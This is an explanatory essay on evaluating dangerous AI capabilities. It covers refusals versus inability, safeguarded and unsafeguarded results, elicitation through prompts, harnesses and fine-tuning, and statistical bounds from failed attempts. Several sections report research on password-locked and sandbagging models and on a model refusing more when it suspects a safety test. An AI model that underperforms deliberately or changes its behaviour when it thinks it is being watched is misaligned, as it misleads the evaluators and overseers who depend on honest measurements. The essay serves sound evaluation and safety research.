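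There is also some evidence that hazardous questions are harder. When Jin and colleagues restricted their knowledge test to the 304 of its 3,773 questions that concern specific hazards, accuracy fell for eleven of the twelve models, by as much as 7.3 points. Difficulty may not explain the whole drop, because the researchers scored empty replies as wrong and a filter is more likely to block those 304 questions.

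### Testing a model that doesn't refuse

The most direct way to tell refusal apart from inability is to run the test on a helpful-only model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* sets two demanding conditions for such a model: it should comply with every request it can fulfil, and it should do at least as well as the released model on subjects where neither refuses. Evaluators can check the second condition by giving both models the same harmless tasks. If the helpful-only model does noticeably worse on a harmless subject such as protein dyes, its failures on hazardous procedures don't show that the released model would fail too.

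The developer may have to build a version of the model that does not refuse specially for the evaluation, because developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse in the same stage. In that case, no earlier copy has all of the skills and none of the refusals.

The label "helpful-only" also doesn't guarantee that a model complies. The paper's review of what companies had published by early 2025 found that Meta described some models in its cyber tests as running "without guardrails", though they still refused requests. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without defining how low the refusal rate was. Evaluators should count refusals here too and report the same bounds. If a helpful-only model refuses 4 of 200 questions, the bounds are only 2 percentage points apart, which rarely matters.

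Access is a bigger obstacle for outsiders. The same review found that independent evaluators, including METR and the UK government's institute, had mostly tested released models through the companies' services. Developers have a legitimate reason for caution, because thieves would want to steal a copy of the model that refuses nothing. But a government body that can test only the version with safeguards has to rely on the developer's word about what the model can do without them.

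### Harmless substitutes

Evaluators without a helpful-only model can ask questions that require the same skills but give the model no reason to refuse, such as the dye problem. Because the skill must carry over to the hazardous task, evaluators make these questions as close to that task as possible, but then the model starts refusing again.

Models may refuse even a harmless question if its topic is too close to a dangerous one. Most of the 52 models tested on BioTIER answered more than 98 percent of its harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7 percent. Marshall and colleagues had deliberately included topics that border on dangerous ones, and the prompts these two models wrongly refused clustered there. Harmless substitutes therefore work worst for the most heavily guarded models, which are also the models whose refusals leave the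 most unknown about their abilities. An evaluator who uses harmless substitutes has to count the refusals and can't assume that a model made a real attempt at a question just because it was harmless.

### Separate results with and without safeguards

A report that gives only one set of results leaves out something a reader needs. With the safeguards on, a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the safeguards worked. With the safeguards off, a high score doesn't show whether the public could get at the ability. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* therefore argues for publishing both, and sets out what each combination would suggest:

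| | Service consistently refuses dangerous requests | Service often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found without safeguards | Minimal risk; probably safe even to publish the weights | Possibly safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| Dangerous ability found without safeguards | Possibly safe as a restricted service; don't publish the weights | Stronger safeguards needed before any release |

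The top row depends on a finding of "no dangerous ability", which is hard to establish even when the model answers every question.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, developed in consultation with 23 experts. They ask developers to name the exact model version, list the safeguards active during the test, and describe any adjustments made for those safeguards. This is a modest request, and a report that omits these details is almost impossible to interpret. They also warn that publishing results only for safeguarded models makes those models look less dangerous than they would be if someone bypassed the safeguards.

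### FAR.AI's case study

The AI safety organization FAR.AI tried to apply the two-part scheme from outside. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tested four models that are now old. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions as a stand-in, because they considered these questions too mild to trigger filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and measured how often each model complied.

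| Model | Accuracy on WMDP chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70 to 75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70 to 75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The paper sorts the models using thresholds of 60 percent accuracy and 20 percent compliance. GPT-4o exceeded both, which the paper calls a serious safety concern. According to the paper, o1 appeared safe as a controlled service as long as OpenAI kept the weights secure, and the other two models might be safe even with broader access.

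Bowen and colleagues say that the thresholds are arbitrary and that the exercise isn't a formal safety evaluation. Any compliance threshold between 15 and 50 percent would separate GPT-4o from the rest, so the exact choice hardly matters. The accuracy threshold matters more, because setting it at 50 percent would have put Claude 3.5 Sonnet alongside o1 among the models whose weights need protecting. WMDP is also a weak stand-in for dangerous capability. It tests only knowledge, and its scores would understate even that if the model declined any of the questions.

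The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 doesn't depend on either line. The two models scored about equally well on the chemistry questions, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with less than 15 percent. An evaluator who had only the results from the dangerous requests would have thought that o1 knew far less chemistry.

### Knowledge, defense and harm as separate measurements

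Jin and colleagues scored each of their twelve models on knowledge, defense and harm. For knowledge, they used four-option questions, mostly on the general science that comes before hazardous work. For defense, they scored from 0 to 100 how well the service kept to its limits over a five-turn conversation, and averaged the scores over 298 scenarios. For harm, they asked each model 200 open-ended questions and scored from 0 to 100 how usable the content was, counting only the questions that got an answer.

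If refusal were a symptom of ignorance, the models that knew less should have had the better defenses. The estimates lean the other way:

| Pair of measurements | Rank correlation across twelve models |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and defense | 0.557 |
| Knowledge and harm | 0.469 |
| Defense and harm | 0.326 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant after correction for testing several at once. Twelve models are too few to show whether the true relationships are strong, weak or absent. Jin and colleagues claim only that no measurement can substitute for another.

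Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical knowledge scores, but Claude Opus 4 scored 89.9 on defense and DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.2. Much of the difference comes from empty replies, which Jin and colleagues gave nearly full marks. In the 76 conversations where Claude Opus 4 returned no empty replies, it averaged 69.4, which cuts the gap from about 30 points to 9. Those conversations aren't a fair sample, because they are the ones the filter let through. If the model would have failed completely without the filter in every conversation where all of its replies were empty, its average would drop to 27.1. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the model behind the filter is cautious.

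The scoring adds uncertainty. GPT-4o-mini graded both the conversations and the open-ended answers. When Jin and colleagues had three experts regrade 50 of each, the model's scores were 23.8 points higher than the experts' on defense and 18.4 points higher on harm. It overrated both the strength of the safeguards and the harmfulness of the content. It ranked the items in roughly the same order as the experts, with correlations of 0.78 for defense and 0.63 for harm, so the researchers use its scores only to rank models.

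I would trust even the ranking on harm only loosely.

The twelve models' harm scores range from 69.3 to 78.0, a spread of less than 9 points. The judge scored answers from GPT models 7.9 points above the average of five other automated judges, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points for other families. Still, the results count against the idea that heavily guarded models have little harmful information to reveal, because Claude Opus 4.8 tied for the best defense score and also had the highest harm score when it answered.

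### Whether refusal removes the ability

Research on the internal workings of models helps explain why a model can refuse a task it is able to do. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the parameters that a model depends on to produce harmful answers. They set around 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the model's parameters to zero, choosing those that contributed most to harmful answers and little to ordinary tasks.

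The altered models produced far less harmful content, even when the researchers had also disabled refusal. But the models could still recognize harmful requests, refuse them and explain what made them harmful. Conversely, damaging the parameters behind refusal did not impair the ability to produce harmful answers. When the researchers trained the altered models further on harmful examples, most of the harmful output came back, which suggests that much of the underlying knowledge had survived. Some of the new answers, however, looked like harmful content but contained nothing usable.

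Orgad and colleagues conclude that refusal blocks the use of abilities that safety training leaves largely in place. The results also mean that a model's fluent explanation of why a procedure is dangerous doesn't show that it could carry the procedure out. The researchers connect their result to Ryle's distinction between knowing that and knowing how.

The main experiments used models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the harmful content included hate speech, malware and privacy violations. Writing an insult takes much less skill than troubleshooting a difficult experiment, so the same separation may not hold for expert work in much larger models.

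### What the model takes the test to be

The same model can also refuse a request in one run and not in another. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied whether a model's refusals depend on what it thinks someone is testing. They ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests and read the reasoning it wrote before answering. In some runs the model remarked that the user might be testing its abilities, such as following instructions, and in others that the user might be testing its limits.

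| Remark in the model's reasoning | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| No mention of a test | 34.7% |
| A test of ability | 42.6% |
| A test of safety | 79.8% |

When the researchers compared runs on the same requests, the model still complied about 32 percentage points more often after mentioning a test of ability than after mentioning a test of safety. The difference therefore can't be due only to some requests prompting both a remark about safety and a refusal. The same request could get a refusal on one run and a full answer on another, which a lack of ability can't explain.

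Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted remarks of both kinds into the model's reasoning. In the comparison they emphasize, the choice of remark changed how often the model complied by 21.9 points. However, the paper's results section and discussion give opposite directions for this effect, so the experiment is evidence that the choice of remark matters, but not of which remark raises compliance.

These results don't show that an evaluator can get honest attempts by announcing a capability test. The study varied the model's own remarks, not the user's wording, and the model refused more often when its remarks mentioned a test of ability than when they mentioned no test. The study also relied mainly on one model, and on requests chosen for prompting many such remarks. A more worrying possibility is that a model refuses more when it recognizes a safety test, in which case its refusal rate in tests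 of safeguards would overstate how often it refuses real users.

### What refusals show about the deployed service

Refusals affect the risk from a model that people can reach only through the developer's service, because an ability that the service never lets anyone use does no harm through it. Jin and colleagues estimate this risk by multiplying the share of harmful questions that a model answered by the average harm score of its answers. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 77 percent of the questions with an average score of 75.7, which gives 58.3, the lowest result of the twelve models.

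Most of that protection came from the filter. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a refusal to only 3.5 percent of the questions, while another 19.5 percent got an empty reply. If the filter were off and the model answered the questions that got empty replies as harmfully as the rest, its result would rise to 73.0, above the 69.6 of the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The original result applies to the service with its filter, and 73.0 is closer to the risk if the filter failed or someone stole the weights.

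Even for the guarded service, a test of refusals gives only a lower bound on the harm, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Refusals also protect less when people can get answers from another service, as they often can. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 dangerous prompts. Marshall and colleagues didn't check whether those answers were correct, though, and a wrong answer may be no help.

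Refusal rates can also change quickly. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models in May 2026 and again on July 2, using the same prompts and grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dangerous prompts rose from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, GPT-5.5's fell by 15 percentage points and Grok 4.20's fell by 12, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed almost the same. All four answered the harmless prompts about as often as before. By July, Gemini's service had started to block requests itself, which it had not done in May. A refusal rate therefore applies only to a particular service on the date it was tested, and evaluators have to measure it again whenever the developer changes the safeguards.

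## Drawing out the model's best performance

A helpful-only model can attempt every question on a test and still score below its ability. It may misread a question, stop reasoning too soon, or lose track of its earlier work. Elicitation means removing such obstacles, and the best method depends on the obstacle.

### What holds a score down

Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models: task demands, limits on how much a model can compute before it answers, and interference between processes inside the model.

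A task demand is a challenge that a test adds on top of the ability under study. Hu and Frank (2024) distinguish demands from difficulty in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the problems harder, while turning the sums into stories adds a demand. In the dye example, a subtler fault would make the diagnosis harder, while requiring the answer in a rigid computer-readable format would add a demand.

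*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways to test whether a model has learned English grammar. Language models assign probabilities to words, so researchers can measure the probabilities of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and count a success if the grammatical sentence is more probable. They can also show the model both sentences and ask which is better English. To pass this second test, the model has to interpret the question and report a judgment, as well as knowing the grammar.

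Hu and Levy tested six models on grammar, word prediction and the plausibility of sentences. Reading the models' probabilities nearly always gave better results than prompting them for an answer, so a model that misjudges a sentence when asked may still have learned the grammar. However, the models were small or are now old, and the prompts included no worked examples. Adding some might have narrowed the gap.

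Hu and Frank found that the gap is larger in models with fewer parameters and less training. A test with heavy demands therefore exaggerates the difference between weak and strong models. The form of the questions may explain more of a small model's low score on such a test than it would of a large model's.

Evaluators can't simply switch to reading probabilities, because companies often hide them. OpenAI, for example, withdrew access to them for one model. Probabilities can also reveal knowledge that has little practical use. A model that rates "detergent residue" above three wrong causes helps only a user who has already thought of all four. For a dangerous ability, a gap between the model's probabilities and its prompted answers is best taken as a sign that better elicitation might raise the score.

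Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a task's demands are separate from the ability being tested. Language models did well on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but did worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a programming tool. An evaluator can test this kind of explanation by supplying the tool. If the score recovers, counting was probably the obstacle, and an attacker could overcome it with the same tool.

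Limits on computation matter because a model that has to answer immediately can't work through many steps in sequence. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment by Geiping and colleagues, whose model can repeat an internal processing step many times before it produces a word. In one test sentence, someone putting glow sticks in jars needs larger jars because something was too big, and the model has to identify what was too big. With few repetitions it wrongly favored "jars", and with more it favored "glow sticks". The model and the question were the same, so the wrong answer came from the limit on computation.

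Nanda and colleagues studied interference in a small model trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They found that the model had already developed a general method for these sums, but the answers it had memorized in training still lowered its performance on new ones. Its score improved once further training removed the memorized answers. Prompts and extra reasoning may do little about this kind of interference, so evaluators may have to retrain the model or look inside it.

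### Prompts, examples and more computation

Evaluators usually start with methods that take little effort. If the model's score already exceeds the level that would trigger safeguards, and checks confirm the score, they can stop. They need more elicitation only if the score is below that level.

Rewording the prompt takes less effort than any other method, but its effects are erratic. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team altered five models, training some of them to underperform on certain tests, and another team tried to find out which. The second team tried sixteen system prompts (instructions placed before the user's message) as well as worked examples. Some apparently irrelevant prompts raised the scores of normal models as much as sensible prompts did, and different models responded to different prompts. One of the underperforming models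 gained less from prompting than two of the normal ones. An evaluator who tries a few prompts and sees no improvement has therefore learned little about what the model can do.

Worked examples can show a model what kind of answer the evaluator wants. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. For the dye problem, an evaluator could use a solved case about a badly calibrated scale, which doesn't give away the diagnosis.

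An evaluator can also let the model reason for longer, which developers train reasoning models to benefit from. Muennighoff and colleagues found that allowing more reasoning tokens improved results on hard mathematics and science questions, much as a larger token budget did on AISI's cyber ranges.

Evaluators can also use more computation by having the model attempt a task many times. If they use an answer key to pick the best attempt, the result may overstate what a user without a key would get. But rare successes are still valuable, because they show that the model can produce a correct answer and that training might make it do so reliably.

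### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

Tools and scaffolds usually take more work to build than prompts, but they can make a much larger difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player has to figure out without instructions. ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on the day the model launched in September 2026. It reports best scores of 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

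ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and uses *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue from it. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
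|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The scores measure how efficiently the model plays compared with people, so a score of 62.7 percent doesn't mean it solved 62.7 percent of the games. The two headline figures also come from different levels of effort. The gap between the harnesses is about 36 points when both are run at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. With no reasoning effort, the model scored higher on the Provider Adapter harness than it did at maximum effort on the Standard one.

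On the Standard harness, the model did worse at low effort than with none, so evaluators should try several effort settings. Spending more didn't always raise the score either. One run scored 99.9 percent and cost $18,817, while another scored 62.7 percent and cost $26,098.

An earlier experiment suggests why the harness matters so much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) investigates a surprisingly low score for GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score,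 but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed the same pattern.

ARC Prize reports both results because the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between models, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with features that its developer designed for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's comparable score on that harness is 62.7 percent.

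The higher figure matters more for a dangerous capability, because the adapter uses documented features that any developer, including an attacker, could call. An evaluator who had tested only the Standard harness would have badly underestimated the capability of the systems that customers could build.

Scaffold effects aren't always this large. METR's time horizons changed only modestly when it switched testing software. A harness probably matters most when it doesn't provide something the task requires, such as memory. ARC-AGI-3 requires a model to remember what earlier moves revealed, and a long cyberattack requires much the same.

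A scaffold can also contribute to a model's success. ARC Prize tested Astra with a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model run code it had written. In a maze game, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then added others to handle combat and moving guards. ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Because Astra wrote the programs, the results are still good evidence of its ability. If the evaluators had supplied a finished maze solver, part of the success would have been due to their work.

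### Hiding an ability in order to look for it

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it can bring out abilities that no known prompt does. But when fine-tuning fails to raise a score, the evaluator can't tell whether the ability was absent or the method was too weak. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities they knew the model had.

"Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models" trained each model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password showed how much ability could be recovered. The paper then fine-tuned the locked model without the password and measured how much of the ability came back.

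Their four main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining faults in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from a broad test of academic knowledge called MMLU. The locked models had about 7 billion parameters. For the tasks other than MMLU, the weak model they imitated had about 1 billion. After training on good demonstrations (problems with high-quality answers), they recovered as follows:

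| Task | How much training recovered the ability | Final performance compared with the password |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | One demonstration often recovered most of it | Close |
| Mathematics | One demonstration often recovered most of it | Close |
| Explaining faults in code | A few demonstrations had most of their effect | Clearly lower |
| MMLU | A few hundred demonstrations | Close |

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU took longer because each example carries less information and is easier to memorize. A choice among four options conveys at most two bits, while a full solution shows the model what a serious attempt looks like at every step. For fault explanations, they think the locked model couldn't imitate the reference answers well enough to reach its full performance.

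Training on one kind of problem often restored performance on others, even when the researchers had locked each kind with a different password. This is encouraging for evaluators who have demonstrations for only part of a test. But training on subjects outside the locked set wasn't very effective.

When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their performance with the password, however many demonstrations they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions from evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. The problem gets worse as models improve, because on some tasks nobody will be able to write demonstrations as good as the model's best work.

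### When nobody can write a good demonstration

An evaluator who can recognize a good answer but not write one can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had a locked model attempt 640 problems, kept the 64 best answers, trained the model on them and repeated the cycle up to 50 times.

Reinforcement learning can draw out a locked ability only if the model sometimes succeeds to begin with. In models locked into imitating a weaker model, it recovered most of the ability to write code and explain faults, as long as the weaker model was good enough. It did worse on mathematics when the weaker model was very bad at it, because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward. It achieved nothing with a model locked into producing random words.

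*Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) gives some idea of how often a model has to succeed at the start of training. The study used reinforcement learning to teach Ministral 3 8B twelve physical mechanisms, with up to four examples of each. The model learned the mechanism in 15 of 18 runs with examples and 2 of 6 without, but the difference was too uncertain to show that the examples helped.

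In the two successes without examples, the model's measured success rate on that mechanism was zero before training. A general warm-up on its own correct solutions raised the rate to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it further. Across this model and another, all 22 runs with examples that started from at least 2 percent succeeded. The researchers noticed this threshold only after seeing the results, and below 0.5 percent the starting rate didn't predict which runs would succeed.

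### How far the locking results apply

Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why a real hidden ability might be harder to recover than the ones they locked behind passwords. A password is a simple trigger, while a real model might withhold an ability depending on the context in complicated ways. Their locked models imitated weak but genuine attempts, which gave reinforcement learning something to reward. They had also trained most of the models to be good at the tasks before locking them, which may have made the ability unusually easy to recover.

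Fine-tuning can also be a shallow way of hiding an ability. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models, with 18 million parameters, to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. They locked some by fine-tuning and trained others from scratch with the lock already in place. The models locked from scratch took two to four times as much data to unlock, though still only a small amount. We can't tell from a toy task whether this ratio would hold for a large model, but the result suggests that abilities hidden early in training take more effort to recover.

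Taylor and colleagues repeated the main result on a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. They built two underperforming versions, Cedar and Oak. Cedar underperformed on many tests by imitating a weaker model, while Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges. Training on one correct demonstration from a test was enough to recover the full hidden performance on that test. The researchers showed this for Oak only after the game, because the investigators had run out of time.

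Other kinds of training worked less well. Demonstrations from other tests helped with Cedar but not with Oak. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests raised neither model's score and worsened performance on most tests. The demonstrations therefore have to come from the test being evaluated, at least for a model that underperforms selectively.

More recent experiments recover locked abilities without retraining. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, recorded the internal activity of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters when they were underperforming and when they weren't. They then replaced one component of it at a single layer during the test. For three kinds of lock, this worked in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96 percent of the performance gap. It failed on a fourth kind, which alters activity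 across many layers. To unlock that kind, they had to insert stored activity from a run that included the password.

An auditor who suspects a hidden ability wouldn't normally have a recording of the model doing its best. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) acknowledges this limitation of its own method, which also needs a contrast between good and bad performance. Tan and colleagues substitute a condition that recovers part of the ability without the password. Such methods might eventually help when nobody can write demonstrations, but the researchers tested theirs on multiple-choice science questions, which are very different from a dangerous task.

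Taylor and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms because of its own goals. Llama-3.3-70B is also well behind today's leading models. The locking experiments therefore support fine-tuning as a method, but they don't show that one demonstration will be enough for a frontier model.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

If a model diagnoses the blue tubes correctly only after fine-tuning, its higher score doesn't show whether it had the ability all along or learned it from the training data. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as training that only increases the reliability of behavior the model could already reach, and creation as training that expands what the model can reach.

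The type of training doesn't show whether a model gained an ability or already had it, either. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning adds no new knowledge or reasoning ability, and only makes a model more likely to give correct answers that it could already produce. If that were always true, any ability that appeared after reinforcement learning would have been there before. But *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* treats whether an ability is new as a question to answer case by case, for both reinforcement learning and training on demonstrations.

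Giving the password to Oak, a password-locked model, raised its score on the hacking challenges by 13 percentage points, but training it on one demonstration raised the score by about 35. Removing the lock can't account for the extra gain of roughly 22 points. It might come from ability that even the unlocked model didn't normally show, from something the demonstration taught, or from how the investigators measured the gain. They saved the model at several stages of training and kept the version that scored best on the test, which tends to favor lucky results.

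An evaluator can make several comparisons to narrow this down.

The simplest way to check whether training drew out an existing ability or taught a new one is to sample the model many times before training. If it already succeeds occasionally, training has at least partly made an existing ability more reliable. Finding no successes is weaker evidence that the ability is new. A model with a true success rate of 0.2 percent would fail all 100 of 100 attempts about 82 percent of the time, and reinforcement learning may be able to amplify a rate that low.

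Comparing the training data with what the model can do afterwards also helps to show whether training taught the model a skill or elicited one it already had. One solved case about a badly calibrated scale can't teach a model that detergent turns the dye blue. If the model can identify detergent as the cause after training on that case alone, it must have known the chemistry already. If it trained on 5,000 laboratory faults, it could have learned the chemistry from them. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops a formal framework for separating teaching from elicitation.

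However, even a small amount of training data can teach a model something new rather than only reveal an ability it already had. In Taylor and colleagues' experiments, one demonstration of tic-tac-toe brought most models close to a perfect score. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves it had seen. The test problems must therefore require different solutions from the training problems.

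Finally, an evaluator can give the same training to a model that probably lacks the ability. If it improves as much as the suspect model, both may have learned the ability from the training data. Taylor and colleagues found that two models with no hidden abilities each gained 10 points on one test from a single demonstration. A gain of that size in a suspect model would therefore be weak evidence that it had been hiding an ability.

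How much the answer matters depends on who will have access to the model. If outsiders will have the weights, an ability they could teach the model in an afternoon is nearly as worrying as one it already has. The evaluator should then report how much data, computation and expertise the training took. If users can only send prompts to the developer's service, an ability that the evaluator had to teach says little about what they could do. (Researchers face the same question when an ability returns after unlearning.)

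### Deciding when to stop

Since a better method may always exist, evaluators can only ask whether they have tried at least as hard as the people they worry about would. A lone user of a public chatbot might try a few hundred prompts, while a well-funded group with access to the model's weights could spend months on fine-tuning and scaffolds. Before seeing any results, evaluators should decide how much effort to make, based on what those people might do. Otherwise, they may be tempted to stop as soon as the score looks reassuring.

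When further elicitation stops raising the score, that is a common sign that elicitation is nearly complete, but it is convincing only if the evaluators have tried methods that address different obstacles, including fine-tuning where they can. On the Standard harness, Astra gained 4.5 points when ARC Prize raised the effort setting from high to extra high, and 3.4 more at maximum. An evaluator who changed only that setting might have concluded that the model's limit was somewhere in the sixties. Changing the harness raised the score to 98.6 percent.

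Reading failed attempts is probably the best way to decide what to try next. OpenAI found the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol's harness by examining individual games, after noticing that the model had done well at others that seemed harder. If most failures involve broken tools, lost notes or misunderstood instructions, the score is still weak evidence of the model's limit. Failures are more informative when the model understood the task, had what it needed and made a serious attempt.

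Evaluators can also test their own methods by locking an ability into a copy of the model and giving it to colleagues who don't know the password. Tan and colleagues measure success as

*R* = (*e* − *l*) / (*h* − *l*),

where *l* is the score of the locked model, *h* is its score with the lock open, and *e* is its score after elicitation. If the scores are 20, 70 and 60 percent respectively (invented figures), the colleagues have recovered 80 percent of the hidden ability. A low *R* shows that the elicitation is inadequate. A high one is less conclusive, because a real hidden ability may be harder to find than one that researchers have planted. An *R* above 1 is also possible, as Oak shows, so the score with the password isn't necessarily the model's limit.

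Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models directly on the kind of task they want to evaluate, which removes underperformance whether or not anyone can detect it. This is good advice where feasible, but open-ended research may have no ideal answer to train on, and demonstrations from another model may disrupt how a reasoning model works through problems. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it requires a reliable grader. It could also fail if a model underperforms so consistently that it never produces a good attempt to reward.

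Writing a correct demonstration of a dangerous task may itself be hazardous. Evaluators can train the model on harmless related tasks instead, but this didn't restore Oak's hidden ability. If they have no demonstrations of the task itself and no good way to grade attempts at it, they should report that they couldn't apply the strongest method and treat the score as a lower bound on the model's ability.

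## Deciding what a remaining failure shows

Suppose evaluators have tried better prompts, more tools, several harnesses and fine-tuning, and a model still hasn't worked out why a student's tubes turned blue. One success without cheating would have shown that it can diagnose at least this fault. The failures show only that it didn't succeed with those methods, and the evaluators have to decide how far to generalize from them.

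*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) treats a success as a lower bound on what a model can do and argues that failures can't supply an upper bound. In its main example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows (a common software flaw) in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With a new scaffold from a later project, the same model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent with repeated attempts.

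They are right that failures never guarantee that an ability is missing, but failures can make it unlikely. How unlikely depends on how often the elicitation would have found the ability if the model had it. Suppose evaluators start out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that a model has some ability, and that their methods would reveal it 80 percent of the time (both figures are invented). After a failure, the probability falls to

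0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7),

or about 8 percent. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, this is still well above the 2 percent cutoff for going without safeguards. To get below the cutoff, the methods would have to reveal the ability more than 95 percent of the time. Experiments with password-locked models give some idea of how good a method is, but only for abilities that researchers have hidden themselves.

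A model might also underperform deliberately, in which case its failures show little about what it can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) concludes that anyone who infers inability from behavior alone has to assume the model is cooperating.

### Thirty failures and no successes

Suppose that a model attempts a task 30 times and never succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

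*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5 percent.

After 30 straight failures, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is 9.5 percent. If the true rate were higher than that, 30 straight failures would happen less than 5 percent of the time, so the evaluators can reasonably rule such rates out. They can't rule out a rate of 2 percent, which would produce 30 straight failures about 55 percent of the time.

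A success rate of 2 percent may be enough for an attacker. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts at that rate has an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

More testing lowers the bound slowly. With *n* failures and no successes, it is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 attempts. If the true rate equals the bound, *n* attempts all fail only 5 percent of the time, so an attacker who makes as many attempts as the evaluators did has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To lower that chance to about 3 percent, the evaluators need 100 failures for every attempt the attacker could make.

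### When attempts aren't independent

Thirty attempts with the same prompt differ only in the model's random choice of words, so a misleading prompt or a broken tool may make all 30 fail. If the 30 failures are instead ten attempts at each of three problems, and the model always gets the same result on a given problem, the evaluators have only three independent results. The upper bound on the success rate is then 63 percent instead of 9.5 percent. Evaluators therefore usually learn more from adding different problems and prompts than from repeating the same ones.

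Retrying also helps an attacker less if the model either always solves a problem or never does, as with many of METR's tasks. But between attempts, attackers can read the error message, change the request and keep any work that was right, so their chance of success may be higher than the formula implies.

The 87 percent figure also assumes that the attacker can recognize a success. Suppose an attacker has a quick check that passes every working output and 5 percent of the faulty ones (an invented figure). Of 100 outputs at a 2 percent success rate, about two will work and about five others will pass the check. The five faulty outputs hardly matter if each of the seven takes minutes to try, but if each takes a month of laboratory work, the attacker might run out of time or materials. A failed exploit on a live network may also alert its defenders.

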